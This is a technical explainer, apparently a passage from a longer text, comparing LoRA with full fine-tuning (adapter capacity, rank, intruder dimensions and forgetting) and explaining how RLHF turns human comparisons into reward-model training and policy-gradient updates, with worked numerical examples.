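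*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) proves that LoRA leaves the kernel unchanged if the rank is large enough, and reports that LoRA and full fine-tuning perform similarly on several tasks. Thinking Machines uses this result to explain why attention-only adapters are weak, since such adapters omit the MLP's contributions to the kernel, which are usually the largest.

The proof assumes plain gradient descent, not Adam. According to the 2022 paper, the proof is also meaningful only for tasks phrased as prompts, where the pretrained model needs little adjustment. It doesn't cover later training, when both A and B are changing and the adapter may be running out of capacity.

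### How much an adapter can store

One way to estimate that room is to compare the information an adapter can store with the information in the dataset. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) trained models on artificial sets of facts, whose information content is known, and found that the models could store about 2 bits per parameter. Thinking Machines applies the same figure to adapters.

The loss gives an upper bound on the information in the dataset. A compression program that uses the model's predictions can encode a token with probability p in −log₂ p bits. Adding this up over the first pass through the data gives enough bits to memorise the dataset. Thinking Machines puts the usual figure at about 1 bit per token.

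A rank-256 adapter on all the weight matrices of Llama-3.1-8B has 0.70 billion parameters, so each unit of rank adds about 2.7 million. At 2 bits per parameter, those can store about 5.5 million bits. Ten thousand training answers of 1,000 tokens each contain at most about 10 million bits. Rank 2 could just about hold them, and rank 16 could hold nearly nine times as much. At the same number of bits per token, a billion tokens would need a rank of about 180. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* used as many as 20 billion training tokens, which by this estimate would need an adapter with more parameters than the model itself.

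The 2-bit figure came from training whole models. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) directly measures how much adapters can memorise by training them on sequences of 64 random tokens. Each token was one of 2,048 possibilities, so it carried 11 bits, or 704 bits per sequence. Random tokens have no patterns to learn, so a model can only encode them in fewer bits by memorising them.

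On a model with 2.2 million parameters, adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per parameter, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning. An MLP adapter stored 3.06 bits, while an attention adapter of about the same size stored 2.03. This is another reason to adapt the MLP. Rank-1 adapters on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits, and the figures were still rising when training stopped. Two bits per parameter therefore looks like a reasonable estimate, though Tan and colleagues didn't test larger models.

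They also found that pretraining doesn't increase how much an adapter can store. An adapter on a frozen network with random weights stored 3.23 bits per parameter when training could also adjust the overall scale of the logits, while the same adapter on a pretrained network stored 2.96. Together with the results on intrinsic dimension, this suggests that low ranks work because a pretrained model has less to learn, not because its adapters can store more.

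Ordinary tasks may need very little of an adapter's capacity. Tan and colleagues used SFT to train a 2.2-million-parameter adapter for a small instruction-tuned model on 2,000 addition problems. Accuracy rose from 77% to about 95%, but the adapter stored only about 193 bits specific to the training examples, out of a capacity of over 4 million bits. The 193 bits exclude whatever it learned about addition in general. Still, one bit per token is probably a large overestimate of what an adapter needs to store for tasks that follow a rule.

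However, spare capacity doesn't guarantee that an adapter will learn a fact quickly. In a second task, the researchers hid 36 random eight-digit identifiers in the training data, each containing 26.4 bits of information. After three passes through the data, the adapter had stored an average of 4.5 bits per identifier for those that appeared once and 23.8 bits for those that appeared 16 times.

### Where low ranks fall behind

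Thinking Machines tested how capacity matters on realistic data by training Llama 3 models for one pass over the Tulu 3 instruction-following data and part of OpenThoughts 3, a collection of written-out reasoning. It used ranks from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate at each.

High-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning had almost the same learning curve, with the loss falling linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Lower ranks followed this curve at first, but then their loss fell more slowly. This slowdown generally came earlier the lower the rank. An adapter that is too small therefore makes training less efficient, but it doesn't set a fixed floor on the loss.

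We would expect this from the kernel and capacity arguments, although they aren't precise enough to predict the step at which a given rank will fall behind. High-rank LoRA also didn't match full fine-tuning exactly. On a one-billion-parameter model, it did better on one dataset and worse on the other, which may be random variation.

### Large batches

In training on 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts 3, LoRA fell further behind full fine-tuning as the batch size grew, that is, as each training step averaged the gradient over more examples. The gap was about the same at every rank.

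Thinking Machines suspects that the cause is the product BA itself. Let G be the gradient with respect to the full matrix, η the learning rate and s the multiplier α/r. A plain gradient step in full fine-tuning changes W by −ηG. Taking a step on A and B separately changes the product by

−ηs²(BBᵀG + GAᵀA) + η²s³GAᵀBᵀG

The current values of A and B distort the gradient, and the last term grows with the square of the learning rate. *ODELoRA* (2026) describes this mismatch as a reason why LoRA can depart substantially from full fine-tuning. The mismatch could matter more with large batches, because training takes fewer steps over the same data and each step has to make more progress. This is plausible, but the batch-size experiment doesn't establish it.

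The penalty is usually avoidable, because both methods reached their lowest loss with small batches. *Beware of the Batch Size* (2026) also found that smaller batches worked better for both. Lee and colleagues tuned the learning rate for a rank-128 adapter on a one-billion-parameter model and found that accuracy on maths problems began to fall at a batch size of 256.

### Replications and contradictions in 2026

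The largest follow-up mostly supports Thinking Machines' findings. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on nine Qwen3 and Llama models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The data came from customers of the researchers' employer, the AI infrastructure company Baseten, with 5,000 examples for each of four tasks. Full fine-tuning matched or beat rank-64 LoRA in all 72 comparisons, but LoRA kept a median of 98% of the improvement. The average gap in loss shrank from 0.008 nats in the smallest model to 0.003 in the largest. A gap of 0.01 nats means the LoRA model gives each correct token about 1% less probability on average.

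Their results for different ranks were similarly close. Rank 8 was 0.006 to 0.010 nats worse than rank 64, and rank 128 was barely better than rank 64. They used a single learning rate for all ranks, so some of the difference may come from tuning. They found that LoRA's best learning rate was about 33 times that of full fine-tuning, not ten times as Thinking Machines had found. However, they tried rates roughly a factor of three apart, and the loss changed little near the best one, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

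*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) shows that the choice of learning rate can create an apparent gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning. A classifier trained with LoRA to recognise unsafe prompts initially scored about two percentage points below one trained with full fine-tuning. After a learning-rate search for both methods, LoRA scored 84.45% and full fine-tuning 84.07%, and a statistical test over 15 runs of each found them equivalent to within one percentage point.

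Average scores can also hide differences between examples. *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) looked at sentence pairs to which human annotators had given different labels. The loss on these pairs rose during LoRA training but fell during full fine-tuning. The paper attributes this to the limited rank, which may make an adapter fit contested examples less well as it learns the clearer ones.

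*Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) reports a much more serious failure. It trained Qwen3-8B on conversations that follow multi-step procedures, such as handling an insurance claim, and had another model grade the results. On insurance claims, a rank-128 adapter scored 2.10 for task success, compared with 4.47 for full fine-tuning. Raising the rank from 32 to 128 narrowed the average gap across all grading criteria only from 2.17 to 1.93.

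A lack of storage is unlikely to explain the gap, although the paper's title attributes it to low rank. By O'Neill and colleagues' count, a rank-128 adapter on all of this model's matrices has about half a billion parameters, enough to store a billion bits. The insurance data contained 2,700 conversations, so each would have to be more than 350,000 tokens long to fill the adapter. Quadrupling the rank also helped only a little, which suggests another cause, perhaps the learning rate or how A and B train together. If the gap remains with the best learning rate for each method, long procedures would be a real exception to the finding that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small datasets.

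## Does LoRA change the model in the same way as full fine-tuning?

LoRA and full fine-tuning can reach the same score on a task while changing the model's weights in different ways. The resulting models may differ in how much of their earlier ability they have lost, which is called forgetting. The experiments below all use next-token prediction or SFT, so they don't establish how much a model forgets under reinforcement learning.

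### Learning less and forgetting less

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning by training Llama-2-7B on code and on maths. In continued pretraining, the model trained on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or mathematical web pages. In instruction fine-tuning, it trained on questions with answers, about 73 million tokens for code and 103 million for maths, for up to 16 passes. The LoRA adapters had ranks of 16, 64 and 256 and covered every weight matrix in each layer. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each method.

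They measured learning on 164 Python problems (HumanEval) and on school maths problems (GSM8K). They measured forgetting by averaging the model's accuracy on three tests of common sense and school science. The table gives scores in per cent. A model's forgetting score doesn't always come from the same checkpoint as its best task score.

| Training | Best task score, full | Best task score, LoRA rank 256 | Unrelated tests, full | Unrelated tests, LoRA rank 256 |
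|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 26.3 | 22.4 | 54.5 | 61.7 |
| Maths, continued pretraining | 29.3 | 20.3 | 61.3 | 61.6 |
| Code, instructions | 49.7 | 49.8 | 41.4 | 50.9 (rank 64) |
| Maths, instructions | 64.2 | 63.4 | 55.9 | 56.7 |

In continued pretraining, LoRA did not match full fine-tuning at any rank tested, which is consistent with the estimate of adapter capacity. On code, the rank-256 adapter needed 20 billion tokens to perform about as well as full fine-tuning did with 4 billion.

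In instruction fine-tuning, LoRA at rank 256 roughly matched full fine-tuning, but after four passes over the code data, rank 16 reached only 35.8% and rank 64 reached 41.7%. Limited capacity doesn't easily explain the result at rank 64. An adapter of that rank has about 160 million parameters, enough to store 320 million bits at 2 bits per parameter, while the 73 million training tokens contain roughly 73 million bits. The cause may be how the adapter trains.

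LoRA caused much less forgetting than full fine-tuning on code, but only very slightly less on maths. Biderman and colleagues therefore concluded only that LoRA seems to offer the better trade-off for code and full fine-tuning for maths. On a general mixture of instruction data, even low-rank LoRA matched full fine-tuning.

### The rank of full fine-tuning's updates

Biderman and colleagues also took the SVD of ΔW after full fine-tuning on the Python text. The number of singular directions needed to account for 90% of its squared size was 10 to 100 times a typical LoRA rank, even at the earliest checkpoint, and it grew with more training. MLP updates had higher ranks than attention updates.

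A high-rank update from full fine-tuning doesn't show that the task requires one. Adding small random noise to a weight matrix gives a similar spread of singular values, and Biderman and colleagues note that a low-rank solution might exist even if full fine-tuning doesn't usually find it. They analysed only continued pretraining, where LoRA did worst.

Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond LoRA vs. Full Fine-Tuning*, tested this more directly on three fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B models. They replaced each ΔW with its best rank-128 approximation, which discarded 45% to 64% of the squared size in the median matrix, depending on the task. The models lost only 1.4 to 4.9 percentage points and kept at least 85% of their improvement from fine-tuning. Much of a full update therefore seems to matter little for the task, though it may still affect how the model behaves elsewhere.

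### Intruder dimensions

Two updates of the same rank can still change a weight matrix in different directions. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the singular vectors of weight matrices before and after training. Full fine-tuning made small changes to the leading singular vectors, while LoRA often added new ones, which the researchers call intruder dimensions.

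An intruder dimension is a singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix that has a low cosine similarity to every singular vector of the original. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors of length 1. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The detection algorithm works as follows:

1. Compute the SVD of the original matrix and of the fine-tuned matrix.
2. Take the k singular vectors of the fine-tuned matrix with the largest singular values. The main experiments use k = 10.
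3. For each one, find its highest cosine similarity to any original singular vector.
4. If that value is below a threshold ε, count the vector as an intruder.
5. Add up the counts over all the matrices in the model.

An intruder is a new mixture of the original singular directions that doesn't closely resemble any one of them. This is possible even though the original directions span the whole space. Suppose a matrix has 100 original singular directions, and a new vector has a component of 0.1 along each. Its length is 1, because 100 × 0.1² = 1, but its cosine with each original direction is only 0.1. With 4,096 directions, each cosine could be as low as 1/64, or about 0.016.

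Suppose the original singular values are all at most 1, and an adapter adds an outer product of size 5 along the evenly spread vector. The largest singular value of the sum is then at least 4, and its singular vector is close to the new one. If an update of the same total size were spread evenly over 100 perpendicular directions, each piece would have size 0.5, and none would dominate the matrix.

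### Which models have them

Shuttleworth and colleagues examined RoBERTa-base, a small text-classification model that they trained on six tasks, and Llama models that others, including Biderman and colleagues, had trained. On RoBERTa, intruders appeared consistently at ranks up to 16. On Llama-2-7B they appeared at ranks up to at least 256, but a rank-2048 adapter trained on maths had none among its top ten vectors. Full fine-tuning almost never produced intruders among the top ten. But when the researchers looked beyond the leading vectors of the models trained on code, LoRA and full fine-tuning had similar numbers of intruders.

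The product BA is probably part of the cause. If A and B each stretch one direction by 3 and another by 1, and the directions line up, BA stretches them by 9 and 1, so multiplication concentrates the update in a few directions. When Shuttleworth and colleagues froze A with equal singular values and trained only B, the number of intruders fell sharply. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (Sawada and Goyal, 2026) also reports a result consistent with this: standard LoRA updates have an effective rank far below the rank the developer chose. Effective rank is roughly the number of directions that carry a substantial share of the update.

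In *The Intruder Threshold*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) used W's singular values to estimate how strong the largest piece of an update must be before an intruder appears. In full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the update was spread over roughly 350 to 390 directions, and its largest piece was 100 to 200 times too weak to produce an intruder. With LoRA, the result depended heavily on the base model. Under one training recipe at rank 256, no matrices in OLMo-2-7B had intruders, compared with 91% in Mistral-7B. These estimates come mostly from single training runs.

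The number of intruders also doesn't measure how much of the update they carry. *VeFA* (2025) found intruders in a larger RoBERTa model too, but some layers had a moderate number that carried a lot of the update, while others had more intruders that carried less of it.

### Do intruders cause forgetting?

To find out, Shuttleworth and colleagues took finished LoRA models and shrank the top intruder in each matrix:

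W_new = W + ΔW + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

Here σ is the intruder's singular value, and u and v are its singular vectors. Setting λ to 1 changes nothing, and setting it to 0 removes the intruder. The researchers measured forgetting as the rise in loss on a sample of pretraining text. The table shows the effect of halving the intruders (λ = 0.5), as a percentage change from the unmodified LoRA model:

| Model and task | Rank | Task accuracy | Forgetting |
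|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions | 8 | −0.6 | −45.0 |
| RoBERTa, MultiNLI | 1 | −2.7 | −13.7 |
| RoBERTa, fact checking | 8 | +0.7 | −13.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, maths | 16 | −6.6 | −40.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, maths | 256 | +1.8 | −25.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, code | 64 | −3.3 | −8.3 |

Milder shrinking often reduced forgetting with almost no loss of accuracy. With λ = 0.7, the duplicate-question model forgot 33.2% less and lost no accuracy. Enlarging the intruder dimensions increased forgetting. As a control, the researchers shrank an original singular vector of similar size, which also increased forgetting.

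This is good evidence that intruders cause some of the forgetting. The paper's abstract calls LoRA's forgetting "vastly localized" to them, which the results don't support. Even with λ = 0.1, forgetting in the RoBERTa models fell by only 10% to 52%. The researchers shrank just one intruder per matrix, so other intruders may account for some of the remaining forgetting.

The control is also limited because an original singular vector encodes things the model learned in pretraining, so shrinking it should do harm. A better comparison would be with another part of the LoRA update. Xie and Alanwar came closer to this by strengthening adapters either only in matrices above their intruder threshold or only in matrices below it, with the same total change in weights. Mistral-7B's perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) on Wikipedia text rose from 4.9 to 9,340 when they changed the matrices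 above the threshold, and to 39 when they changed those below it. On Qwen and Llama, however, changing the matrices above the threshold did only about 1.5 times as much damage as changing those below it. Intruders seem to matter in all of these models, but how much they matter varies greatly.

### Does LoRA protect the base model?

LoRA often forgets less than full fine-tuning at the settings developers normally use, and not only because it learns less. In Shuttleworth and colleagues' main RoBERTa experiments, the two methods reached about the same accuracy, but loss on pretraining text rose less with LoRA on all six tasks.

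Rank-8 adapters trained on MultiNLI at several learning rates reached similar accuracy, but higher rates produced more intruder dimensions and more forgetting. At the highest rates, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. Across these runs, the number of intruder dimensions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with forgetting and no significant correlation with accuracy. On Llama-2-7B, the correlation with forgetting was weaker, at 0.59.

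The results also varied with the scaling constant α. With α = 2r, high-rank adapters on RoBERTa had few or no intruders. With α fixed at 8, adapters of every rank had them, and forgetting was much worse at high ranks, although task accuracy was about the same. The effect may not come from α alone, because Shuttleworth and colleagues lowered the learning rate as α rose in the α = 2r runs, to keep their product constant.

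A simple approximation helps to explain why these settings have such an effect. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, assume that pretraining ends near a minimum of its loss, where the gradient is close to zero. A small change Δθ to the weights then raises the pretraining loss by about

½ Δθᵀ H Δθ

where H is a matrix that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Doubling the whole update roughly quadruples the forgetting. Two updates of the same size can also cause very different amounts of forgetting if one lies along directions of sharper curvature. The approximation breaks down for large updates.

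If the size of the update matters this much, full fine-tuning should also forget less at a lower learning rate. Liu and colleagues tested this by comparing many learning rates and intermediate checkpoints for each method. On GPT-2-small, when full fine-tuning used the same optimiser as pretraining, for every LoRA checkpoint there was a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. Higher LoRA ranks gave better trade-offs between learning and forgetting than lower ones. The researchers could reproduce Biderman and colleagues' pattern by keeping only the learning rate that gave each method its best task score.

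Liu and colleagues also found that full fine-tuning had the better trade-off on Llama-2-7B, but they tested that model only on maths, where Biderman and colleagues had already found the same. Liu and colleagues tested code only on the much smaller GPT-2, so LoRA may still have an advantage on code in larger models.

Other comparisons are similarly mixed. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to absorb new knowledge, using the same learning rate for both methods. On a medical test, LoRA learned 193 items and forgot 286, while full fine-tuning learned 191 and forgot 264. On three other tests, the two methods also learned about equally, and LoRA forgot as much as full fine-tuning or slightly less. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared LoRA with five other methods that train few parameters, and LoRA forgot the least in 9 of 12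 settings. In one of the other three, a high learning rate made LoRA forget the most.

A model can therefore still forget when trained with LoRA. A developer who needs to preserve a model's other abilities should measure them directly and try lower learning rates, which help some models more than others. When Xie and Alanwar halved the learning rate for their Mistral adapter, perplexity rose by 1.12 instead of 4.71, and accuracy on maths problems was at least as high. Qwen2.5-7B had forgotten little at the original rate, and halving it reduced the rise in perplexity only from 0.35 to 0.14.

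### Training on one task after another

Continual learning means training a model on a series of tasks while trying to keep its performance on the earlier ones. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in turn. After each task, they merged the adapter into the weights and started a new one. To test an earlier task, they retrained only the small output layer for it, so the scores measured how much useful information remained in the rest of the network.

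LoRA and full fine-tuning began with equal accuracy on the first task. As training moved on to later tasks, accuracy on the earlier ones fell faster with LoRA at every rank, and the lowest ranks did worst. Each merged adapter added its own intruder dimensions, so they accumulated, while full fine-tuning largely preserved the original singular vectors. The researchers recommend keeping a separate adapter for each task, which avoids the problem as long as the task is known when the model is used.

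In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, Pandey (2026) reports the opposite. On a sequence of four tasks, BERT-base, a similar model, lost an average of 19.9 percentage points on earlier tasks with full fine-tuning and 0.6 points with rank-8 LoRA.

LoRA most likely forgot less because it had learned little. Pandey used the same learning rate for both methods, although LoRA usually needs one about ten times higher. Final accuracy averaged 64.5% for full fine-tuning and 59.5% for LoRA. Adding back the accuracy lost on the three earlier tasks suggests that the models averaged about 79% and 60% just after learning each task. In the same study, forgetting dropped sharply once more than about 95% of the parameters were frozen, and training only the output layer came close to LoRA's result. This fits Pandey's view that freezing the network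 protects it, but also the view that these models learned little. Shuttleworth and colleagues' experiment is more informative for merged adapters because both methods started from the same accuracy, though it too covers only a small classification model.

### Equal losses and unequal models

These differences are consistent with Thinking Machines' finding that well-tuned LoRA matches full fine-tuning in loss. That finding applies to text like the training data, and models with the same loss on that text can still behave differently on other text.

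Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, and every training input is a multiple of (1, 0). The weight updates (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 3) have the same effect on every training output, so they give the same loss. For the input (0, 1), the first update changes nothing, while the second adds 3 to the output. Real datasets cover many more directions, but a narrow dataset still leaves the update unconstrained in many others.

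The gradient-kernel argument predicts that early in training, high-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning also have similar effects on unrelated text. But intruder dimensions grow gradually as training continues, and the argument may no longer apply by then.

The models can also differ on the task itself. Biderman and colleagues generated 50 programs for each HumanEval problem and counted how many were different. The base model produced the most variety, the fully fine-tuned model the least, and the LoRA model an amount in between. This held for both correct and incorrect programs. The measure is crude, since it counts two programs as different even if only their formatting differs, but average accuracy doesn't measure variety at all.

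### Mixing the two kinds of update

Some researchers now combine full and low-rank updates in one model. Tang and colleagues first tuned each method separately on three small models and three tasks. Full fine-tuning was at least 4.2 percentage points better than any LoRA rank at learning counterfactual statements. Rank-128 LoRA was 2.3 to 4.0 points better than full fine-tuning at answering medical questions. The best LoRA rank was within a point of full fine-tuning at writing database queries.

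Their method, Mixture of LoRA and Full (MoLF), gives each weight matrix a rank-128 adapter and also leaves the matrix itself trainable. At every step the program computes gradients for both and updates Adam's averages for both, but it changes only the one with the higher score:

score = (η/N) Σ m² / (√v + ε)

The sum runs over the N parameters of the matrix or the adapter, η is the learning rate, and m and v are Adam's two averages. The score estimates how much the update would reduce the loss per parameter. In all nine settings, MoLF either beat the better of the two separate methods or came within 1.5 points of it.

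MoLF loses LoRA's memory saving because it needs gradients and Adam's averages for every parameter. A version that uses less memory freezes the original matrix and chooses between two adapters. Tang and colleagues didn't measure what the models forgot, so MoLF's task scores don't show whether it preserves the base model's abilities.

*Hybrid-LoRA* (2026) instead chooses before the main training run. It estimates which modules LoRA adapts least effectively, fully fine-tunes the worst 10% and puts rank-16 adapters on the rest. If those modules held 10% of the weights, a 7-billion-parameter model would need about 24 GB of memory by the standard count, roughly 10 GB more than with LoRA alone.

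Sawada and Goyal keep the update low-rank but train the adapter to use more of its available directions. They report that raising the effective rank improves the trade-off between learning and forgetting, although the balance still depends on the configuration.

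## How does RLHF turn human judgements into a training signal?

SFT depends on people writing good example answers, but for many tasks people find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one. In RLHF, people compare answers instead. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

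### From video clips to summaries

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained programs this way to control simulated robots and play Atari games. Contractors picked the better of two clips of a program's behaviour, each lasting one to two seconds, and typically took three to five seconds to choose. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a goal that is hard to write as a formula.

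The reward model makes it practical to train on human judgements. Reinforcement learning can need thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could watch. Christiano and colleagues collected human judgements on less than 1% of the program's interactions and used the reward model to score the rest.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the idea to pretrained language models and added a penalty for moving too far from the original model. One of its tasks was summarisation, where the trained model mostly copied sentences from the source. The labellers liked copied sentences and often disagreed with the researchers about what made a good summary.

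Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, responded by working much more closely with their labellers, giving them detailed instructions and regular feedback. The labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. They collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this feedback to those by the people who wrote the posts 61% of the time, compared with only 43% for a supervised model ten times larger. Some of the gain came from the feedback models writing longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered their preference rates by about 5 percentage points.

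### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from summaries to whatever OpenAI's customers asked for, including stories, brainstorming, translation and questions about code. They hired about 40 contractors after a screening test that measured, among other things, how often applicants agreed with the researchers. Most of the contractors were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Training had three stages:

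1. **Supervised fine-tuning.** Contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 trained on those answers. Contractors had also written most of the prompts, because few customers were yet sending GPT-3 plain instructions.
2. **Reward modelling.** For about 33,000 prompts, mostly from customers, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A 6-billion-parameter reward model learned to predict the rankings.
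3. **Reinforcement learning.** The supervised model generated answers to about 31,000 customer prompts and trained to raise the reward model's scores. This stage used no new human labels.

In the best-known result, labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. The test prompts came from people using earlier InstructGPT models, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. However, results were similar on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and with labellers who had produced none of the training data.

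This result doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because InstructGPT had also trained on the demonstrations. A more informative result is that labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the SFT model of the same size about 73% of the time, so training on human comparisons added a good deal that the demonstrations had not.

InstructGPT also made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21% compared with 41%) on tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but no fewer when it didn't. It showed no clear improvement on tests of social bias.

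RLHF used far less compute than pretraining. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second. Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60, less than 2% as much.

Performance fell on several public benchmarks. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included worked examples. Each benchmark is scored differently, so scores can only be compared within a row.

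| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (passage questions that need counting or arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

For the remedy shown in the last column, Ouyang and colleagues also trained the model to predict ordinary pretraining text during reinforcement learning, using eight times as many text samples as reinforcement-learning answers. This barely affected labellers' preferences, and the researchers called the models trained this way InstructGPT.

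Without worked examples, the DROP score fell from GPT-3's 27.5 to 13.1, and the remedy raised it only to 15.2. The SFT model scored 15.8, so most of that loss was not specific to reinforcement learning.

Even making the penalty for moving away from the reference model 100 times stronger than usual didn't restore the benchmark scores of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, and the reward fell sharply. One likely reason is that the penalty applies only to the model's answers to customers' prompts, so it doesn't directly constrain what the model does with other kinds of text.

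### The reward model as a linear read-out

A reward model is a language model with a different last step. It replaces the matrix that produces the logits with a single learned vector w. The score is the dot product of w and the final hidden state h, the vector that comes out of the last layer:

r = w · h

The program takes h at the last token of the answer, where the attention modules can draw on the whole prompt and answer. Suppose h had only three components and w = (0.5, 0.4, −0.2). An answer with h = (1, 2, −1) would score 0.5 + 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.5, and one with h = (1, 0, 0) would score 0.5. The read-out is simple, but training also adjusts the layers below it, so they can learn to produce hidden states that lie further along w for better answers.

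People don't supply scores, so the training loss has to work from comparisons. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(a preferred to b) = exp(r_a) / (exp(r_a) + exp(r_b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b)))

The reward model's scores are like the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player will beat the other. If two responses score 1.5 and 0.5, the gap is 1, and the predicted probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring response is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 1 / (1 + 0.37) ≈ 0.73.

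The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the choice the labeller made. It is −ln 0.73 = 0.31 if the labeller preferred the first answer and −ln 0.27 = 1.31 if they preferred the second.

The slope of the loss is −0.27 with respect to the preferred answer's score and +0.27 with respect to the other's, so a gradient step pushes the scores apart. The step moves w in the direction of the difference between the two hidden states, (0, 2, −1). With a learning rate of 0.1, w becomes about (0.5, 0.454, −0.227), which widens the gap from 1 to 1.13 and raises the predicted probability to 0.76. If the gap were already 3, the slope would be only 0.05, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly with confidence contribute little.

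Training depends only on the differences between scores, so it doesn't determine which score counts as zero. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores after training so that the human-written summaries averaged zero, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their contractors' demonstrations.

A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data, because each answer appeared in several updates. They solved this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same update and averaging their losses. This also saved computation, since the model had to process each answer only once.

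If 73% of labellers choose answer a, the formula's best-fitting gap is 1, whether every labeller slightly prefers a or most strongly prefer it and a minority strongly prefer the other answer. This matters in practice because InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, and most comparisons were each judged by only one contractor. The reward models predicted the choices of labellers in their training data with 72.4% accuracy and those of other labellers with 69.6%, so they predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller would have.

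The formula also implies that people almost never make mistakes when one option is far better. Christiano and colleagues thought this was unrealistic, so they assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random. This caps the predicted probability of choosing the better option at 95%.

### One reinforcement-learning step

Reinforcement learning treats the language model as a policy, a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. A simple version of one training step works as follows:

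1. The policy generates an answer y to a prompt x.
2. The reward model reads the prompt and the whole answer and gives a score, r.
3. The program subtracts a penalty for departing from the reference model.
4. It subtracts a baseline, which is an estimate of the reward the policy usually gets on this prompt. The result is the advantage, A.
5. It changes the weights to make the sampled tokens more likely if A is positive, and less likely if A is negative.

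*A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the usual gradient for the last step. For a single answer, it is

A · Σ_t ∇ log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

where π is the policy's probability for token y_t, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Training moves the weights along this gradient, uphill, because the aim is to increase the reward.

The penalty in step 3 is β times the logarithm of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x), the probability of the answer under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. The average of this logarithm over many sampled answers is the KL divergence between the two models. Ouyang and colleagues used the SFT model as the reference and set β to 0.02.

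Suppose the answer is 100 tokens long, and the policy's log-probability for each token is 0.1 higher than the reference model's. The logarithm of the ratio is then 100 × 0.1 = 10, and with a β of 0.02 the penalty is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2. If the reward model's score is 1.5 and the baseline is 0.3, the advantage is 1.5 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 1. A logarithm of 10 means the policy is about 22,000 times as likely as the reference model to write this exact answer, so this β lets the policy change a lot.

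The earlier three-token vocabulary, with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, shows how the update changes a token's probability. If the policy samples the second token, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the logits is (−0.67, 0.76, −0.09). Applying the update directly to the logits with a step size of 0.5 raises the token's probability from 0.24 to 0.39 if the advantage is 1, or lowers it to 0.14 if the advantage is −1. Real training uses far smaller steps and changes the weights, not the logits.

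Apart from the factor A, this is the same gradient as in SFT. SFT raises the probability of answers that somebody else supplied, while reinforcement learning can raise or lower the probability of answers the policy itself generated.

Subtracting the baseline makes training less noisy. Without it, if every score were positive, each update would raise the probability of whatever answer the policy had just sampled, even a poor one. Good answers would become more likely overall only because their increases were larger. Subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change the average gradient. Probabilities have to sum to 1, so raising the probability of every possible answer in proportion to how often it is sampled has no net effect.

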